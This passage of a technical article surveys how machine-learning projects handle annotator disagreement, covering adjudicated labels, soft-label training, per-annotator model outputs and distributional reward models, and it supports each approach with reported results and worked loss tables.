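Adjudication does not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also gave the new model higher-resolution images, which matters when the signs of disease are tiny. They kept the ordinary labels for training and used the adjudicated grades as a tuning set, to choose the model's settings and decide when to stop training. A supervisor who has time to settle only a small number of labels carefully may therefore find them more useful for choosing between models than for training them.

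The approach depends on disputes having answers that experts can find. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* gives evidence that disputes over retinopathy grades do. Four panels of graders settled their differences through an online tool and reached nearly the same grades as specialists who had used the usual procedure, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Panels could still share a mistake learned in training. But if each panel had only settled on its own conventions, as the pairs of researchers who scored chatbot replies did, their grades would probably have differed much more.

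### Wrong labels and hard items

The multiplier from the previous section helps explain why the effects of filtering vary so much. If errors are random, a label with probability q of being right is worth about (2q − 1)² times as much as a correct label.

| Chance that the label is right | Approximate value | What removing it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Saves training time |
| 67% | 0.11 | Loses a little information |
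| 90% | 0.64 | Loses a lot of information |
| 10% | Harmful as it stands; 0.64 if reversed | Helps, but reversing it helps more |

When Meta's annotators split two to one on a pair, a label picked at random had a 67% chance of matching the majority. Such labels carry little information, so including them in the reward model's training data made little difference. Gooding and Mansoor's most evenly split pairs were almost useless for training. Many of the pairs that Liu and colleagues discarded belong in the last row, where the labels favored the wrong response and a model could learn the same errors. Disagreement between annotators cannot reveal these errors when each pair has only one label, so people had to find them using guidelines and tools.

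The effect of removing examples also depends on how much data a project has. A project with 40 million pairs can drop a third of them and still have more than enough. In the OpenAI summary project, however, halving the data lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Checking also helps less when the question is subjective. Liu and colleagues measured how well different ways of labeling reproduced the labels that their annotators had settled on. Having people work with language models, rather than without them, raised agreement with these labels from 81% to 87% on objective pairs, where there was something to look up, but only from 76% to 77% on subjective pairs. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the annotators had used similar tools to produce the settled labels.

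Some disagreements don't change the training data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to rate answers to legal questions on qualities such as correctness and completeness, then turned the ratings into preference pairs. Disagreements between the models reversed the preference in only 1.2% of the pairs and left it unchanged in 91.7%. A project can run the same check before paying for adjudication to see how many disputes would change a training example. However, if the models share a bias, the data will look more robust than they are.

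Researchers have also proposed filters to try to separate errors from legitimate differences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict the recorded preference, and keeps disagreements about degree, such as whether the worse answer is "normal" or "bad". This is sensible if the recorded preference is right, but whichever road-trip summary is recorded as better, half the annotators would disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests removing or down-weighting labels from annotators who contradict themselves, and items where a small change in wording changes the answers. This would keep a disputed item if the people who disagree about it are consistent, but it would also keep every label from an annotator who always prefers the longer answer.

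## Training experiments that preserve the spread of labels

A project can keep all disputed labels and train a model to predict how annotators would disagree. The model can learn to predict what share of annotators would choose each label, which label each annotator would give, or how widely annotators' scores for a chatbot answer would vary.

### Learning the share of votes

A soft label is a training target that records the share of annotators who chose each label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) gives the example of a post that two annotators call hateful and one calls offensive. A majority vote turns this into a target of 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "offensive", whereas the soft label is 0.67 and 0.33.

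Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target and the model's prediction:

loss = −sum over labels of (share of annotators who chose the label × natural logarithm of its predicted probability)

This table gives the loss for three predictions about the post, with the rest of the probability going to "offensive".

| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
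|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.03 |

The loss with the majority label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the post is hateful, whereas the loss with the soft label is lowest when the model predicts 67% and is higher at 95% than at 50%.

Averaging the losses for the three votes gives the same loss as using the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random each time the model sees the item also gives the same loss on average. Training on soft labels therefore gives the model the same information as training on every label, which Meta tried with its chat characters.

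Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, made an influential early case for training on the spread of labels. More than 2,500 people sorted 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck, giving about 51 judgements per photograph. The researchers argue that people's confusions are informative, because a model that mistakes a dog for a cat will probably cope better with new pictures than one that mistakes it for a truck. A majority label is the ideal training target only if everyone would choose it.

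In one experiment, researchers trained eight kinds of image classifier on soft labels and on single labels. On average, soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, where "deer" included ibexes and gazelles. The models trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong. But people disagreed about the photographs largely because they were blurry, so the results may not apply to disagreement about what is offensive.

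### One output per annotator

A soft label records that one of three annotators dissented, but not which one. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* that this loses a pattern a model could learn. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, and different annotators label each post. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the majority labels contradict each other, even though every annotator may have been consistent.

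Their solution is a single language model with a separate output for each annotator. The shared part turns a post into a list of numbers, and each output is trained to predict one person's label from those numbers. A post directly trains only the outputs of the people who labeled it, while everyone's labels train the shared part. In a hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, each post trains about three outputs. For a new post, all 18 outputs make a prediction, and a developer can take the majority.

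Davani and colleagues tested this on seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions. The model predicted majority labels as well as or better than one trained directly on them. Disagreement among its outputs also predicted disagreement among annotators better than the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty did. They see disagreement among the outputs as a way to decide which posts a person should review.

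*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each group instead of each person. This needs less computation, and it outperformed both majority-label models and models of individual annotators on the datasets tested.

### Reward models that predict a spread

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs, then tested whether reward models' outputs reflect such disputes. They trained eight-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

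One standard model learned to predict the annotators' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. On pairs where annotators agreed on the better answer, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. The average difference was 1.22 points on disputed pairs and 1.34 points on pairs where each answer had an annotator who clearly preferred it. Training a language model on these scores would therefore reward a style that divides people nearly as much as one that almost everyone prefers.

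Training on every annotator's label made a standard model less decisive in general, but Zhang and colleagues report that it still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. On MultiPref, the average probability that the model gave to its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

They then trained reward models that predict a distribution. One version predicts an average score and a variance for each answer, with the variance describing how much annotators' scores would differ. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference.

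The following table shows two cases in which answer A leads by half a point on average. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 points in the first case and 2 points in the second.

| Predicted judgement | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| A is clearly better | 2% | 31% |
| A is slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B is slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B is clearly better | under 1% | 16% |

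In the first case, nearly everyone is indifferent or slightly prefers A, while in the second, almost a third of annotators prefer B. A standard reward model that scores A half a point higher than B cannot distinguish the two cases. The new model can, because it is trained to predict the share of annotators who gave each judgement. A second version, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of annotators who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

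Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the retinal study, to measure how well models detected disputed pairs. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing at random would score 0.5. For standard models, a small gap between the two scores counted as a sign of dispute. Accuracy in the table is the share of annotators' preferences that the model predicted correctly.

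| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Standard, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved detection by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little change in accuracy. The training method also matters, as an earlier average-and-variance model whose training ignored ties and the strength of preferences reached an AUROC of only 0.549 on MultiPref and an accuracy of 53.3%.

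Even an AUROC of 0.648 is modest. If the models' divisiveness ratings for agreed and disputed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs will catch about 38% of disputed ones. If 15 of every 100 pairs are disputed, only about six of the 23 flagged pairs would be disputed.

That can still be useful for finding examples to read. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots, by how divisive the answers to them seemed. They read the top 50 and found 21 that some models complied with and others refused, and eight that were open to several readings.

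### Closer to the annotators, but not always more accurate

Results from 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare when grouped by what they measure. One group uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. For the post on which annotators split two to one, a prediction of 67% "hateful" gives a divergence of 0, and a prediction of 95% gives about 0.4.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a small image classifier on the photographs from Peterson and colleagues and averaged the results of ten runs. They also tried two common techniques that make a model less certain without using annotator disagreement. Label smoothing moves a little probability from each photograph's single label to all the others, and mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty about each photograph and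 the annotators' disagreement about it.

| Training target | Divergence from annotators | Accuracy | Match with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.57 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.47 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.40 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.36 | 86.9% | 0.39 |

Soft labels brought predictions much closer to the annotators' distribution, but mixup achieved about four fifths of that improvement, so much of the fall in divergence can come from making the model less certain in general. The last column is better evidence that the model learned something about people from soft labels, since only soft labels improved its match with the pictures on which annotators disagreed. Accuracy rose by about one point, roughly as much as it varied between runs.

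Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found lower divergence on three datasets.

| Task | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

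The reported average reduction in divergence is 32%, but that figure matches only the result for photographs. The reductions on the other two tasks were 13% and 16%, so the average across all three tasks is about 20%. Accuracy clearly improved on only one task.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports a larger gain for a model trained to find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in tweets about Covid and immigration. Recall, the share of such tweets that the model found, was 0.61 with majority labels and 0.71 with soft labels. But the test set contained only about 51 of these tweets, so the model trained on soft labels found just five more. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall was slightly lower with soft labels (0.65) than with majority labels (0.67).

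Pastor and Oostdijk also trained the two models with different loss functions. They calculated the soft labels with the Dawid and Skene method instead of using simple shares of votes. The method estimates how likely each label is to be the one true label, so the soft labels express doubt about the right answer rather than the range of opinions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

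Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three annotators mark the emotions in each sentence of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. A model trained on single labels had the highest macro-F1, a measure of correct decisions that gives each emotion equal weight. It scored 0.616, compared with 0.589 for soft labels and 0.607 for soft labels weighted by the intensity of the emotion. But it had the worst cross-entropy with the annotators' votes (lower is better), at 0.681, compared with 0.577 for soft labels and 0.548 for the weighted version.

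These single labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, so the experiment doesn't directly compare soft labels with majority voting. One annotator also labeled only about a tenth of the sentences, and each result comes from a single training run.

*What Majority Labels Hide* compares models trained on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels, the last with one output per annotator. The data are 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labeled as sexist or not by three native speakers of its dialect. Macro-F1, averaged over two language models and three dialects, was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods. The predicted share of annotators who called a comment sexist differed from the actual share by an average of 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with individual labels.

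Soft labels produced a small gain, but predictions generally moved closer to the annotators only on disputed comments and moved further from them on unanimous ones. This would also happen if the models had simply become less certain about everything. In ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones, the soft-label models had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for a simple model based on word counts.

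Careless labeling is unlikely to explain why the models could not predict well from a comment's text whether people would disagree about it. The annotators split on 34% of comments, but they matched hidden gold labels 98.3% of the time and their own earlier labels 93.4% of the time, so their disagreements seem to have been fairly stable.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that hate speech models trained on soft labels were no more accurate than those trained on majority labels, with both matching the majority on 69.1% of posts. However, soft labels lowered the models' average confidence in wrong answers from 71% to 65% on posts that had divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive". This is useful if a moderation team sends uncertain posts to people, but it makes no difference if the system always acts on the most likely label.

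### Annotators who disagree with the rest

Models of individual annotators tend to work worst for people with unusual views, although they are meant to preserve those views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individuals' labels on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people disagreed with the annotator's labels and how badly each method predicted those labels.

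With ratings expressed on a scale from 0 to 1, squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. Predictions were not significantly better for people who had labeled more items.

Some of this is unavoidable because the methods included simple averages, which are bound to do worse for people far from the average. The result still held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of methods. Their measure of disagreement also doesn't separate careless annotators, whose random answers no method can predict, from those with unusual but consistent opinions.

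In the hate-speech experiment, Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a model with 106 outputs, one for each annotator who had labeled at least 50 posts. It matched the majority label on 82.6% of unanimous posts and 54.5% of disputed posts, compared with 80.1% and 57.9% for the majority-label model. They averaged all 106 outputs to get a prediction, which could erase a minority view that one output had learned. Averaging may also explain why the model's confidence in its errors between "hateful" and "offensive" fell to about 50%.

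### What three votes can show

Most projects collect only a few labels per item, so a soft label can be a poor estimate of what a larger group would say. Suppose 80% of potential annotators would call a post hateful, and three of them, chosen at random, label it. The soft label can't be 0.80, because three labels can only give 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. All three annotators will call the post hateful 51% of the time, two will 38% of the time, one will 10% of the time, and none will 1% of the time.

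Supporters of soft labels reply that these errors average out over many items. Singh and colleagues point to their politeness dataset, which had fewer than seven labels per item and still gave lower divergence. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this more directly with the photographs by drawing small samples from the 51 votes. With five votes per picture, the soft-label model had a cross-entropy of 0.586, slightly worse than the 0.563 with 50. In a separate set of runs, a model trained on the majority of all the votes scored 0.728, so by this measure a rough estimate of the spread was better to train on than an accurate majority label.

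They also found that when votes were scarce, training the model on one vote at a time worked slightly better than using soft labels, with a cross-entropy of 0.560 for five votes, but five training runs are too few to be conclusive. Having few votes may do more harm on tasks such as labeling hate speech, where people disagree far more often than they do about photographs of cats and trucks.

Soft labels also preserve mistakes. Random slips pull the recorded shares towards an even split, so the model will learn that a clear preference is more controversial than it is. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a split of two to one could mean one person misread the post. They examined the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted mostly the same words. That makes inattention a less likely explanation,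 although two people can notice the same words and still understand the instructions differently.

### Whose opinions the spread records

Even a precise estimate of annotators' opinions can be a poor guide to the opinions of the people affected. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities involved drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently from graduate students. If a project recruits only graduate students, neither soft labels nor separate outputs can recover the missing opinions.

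If a project has recruited a few people from those communities, a model with one output per annotator can give more weight to the outputs for those people. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes jury learning, in which a developer chooses a panel of annotators and the model predicts how that panel would vote. Muhumuza and colleagues could not use it because their dataset does not record the annotators' backgrounds. They recommend recruiting annotators from the groups that posts target, but warn that repeated exposure to abuse can harm them. At a minimum, they want such work to be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support.

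Preserving disagreement also does not correct errors that all annotators share. The three annotators who always prefer the longer answer produce a soft label of 1 for that answer on every pair. If a fourth annotator follows the supervisor, the soft label for the longer answer drops to 0.75 on pairs where the shorter one is better, and the model still prefers the longer answer. If the model has one output per annotator, a supervisor who has used gold items to establish that the fourth annotator is right can rely on that output alone.

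### When the supervisor needs one answer

A moderation team has to either remove a post or leave it up, and may want one rule for every case. Davani and colleagues argue that keeping annotators' labels separate during training only postpones that decision. The team can still take a majority of the predicted labels, or remove any post that at least a third of annotators are predicted to call hateful. A model trained on majority labels doesn't estimate that share, so it gives the team less information.

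Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a developer might want a chatbot to refuse whenever any user would think it should, or to ask for clarification whenever a request has several readings. Both rules are consistent, but applying them requires knowing about minority opinions. Such a chatbot may also do badly on benchmarks graded by language models. On the divisive WildBench prompts, the grader always ranked answers that complied above refusals, and answers that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

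Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the annotators' distribution is the correct target and not just an estimate of one true label. Whether a disagreement is legitimate depends partly on what the supervisor asked for. If she has decided that wolves count as dogs and four out of ten annotators reject a wolf, a soft label of 0.6 trains the model to give "dog" a probability of 0.6 when she wants 1. She can still get her answer by counting anything above 50% as a dog. But Pradhan and colleagues' annotators mostly rejected such animals when they had no examples. A majority vote and a soft label would then both have favoured the wrong answer by her definition, and she would have had to clarify the instructions or label the wolves herself.
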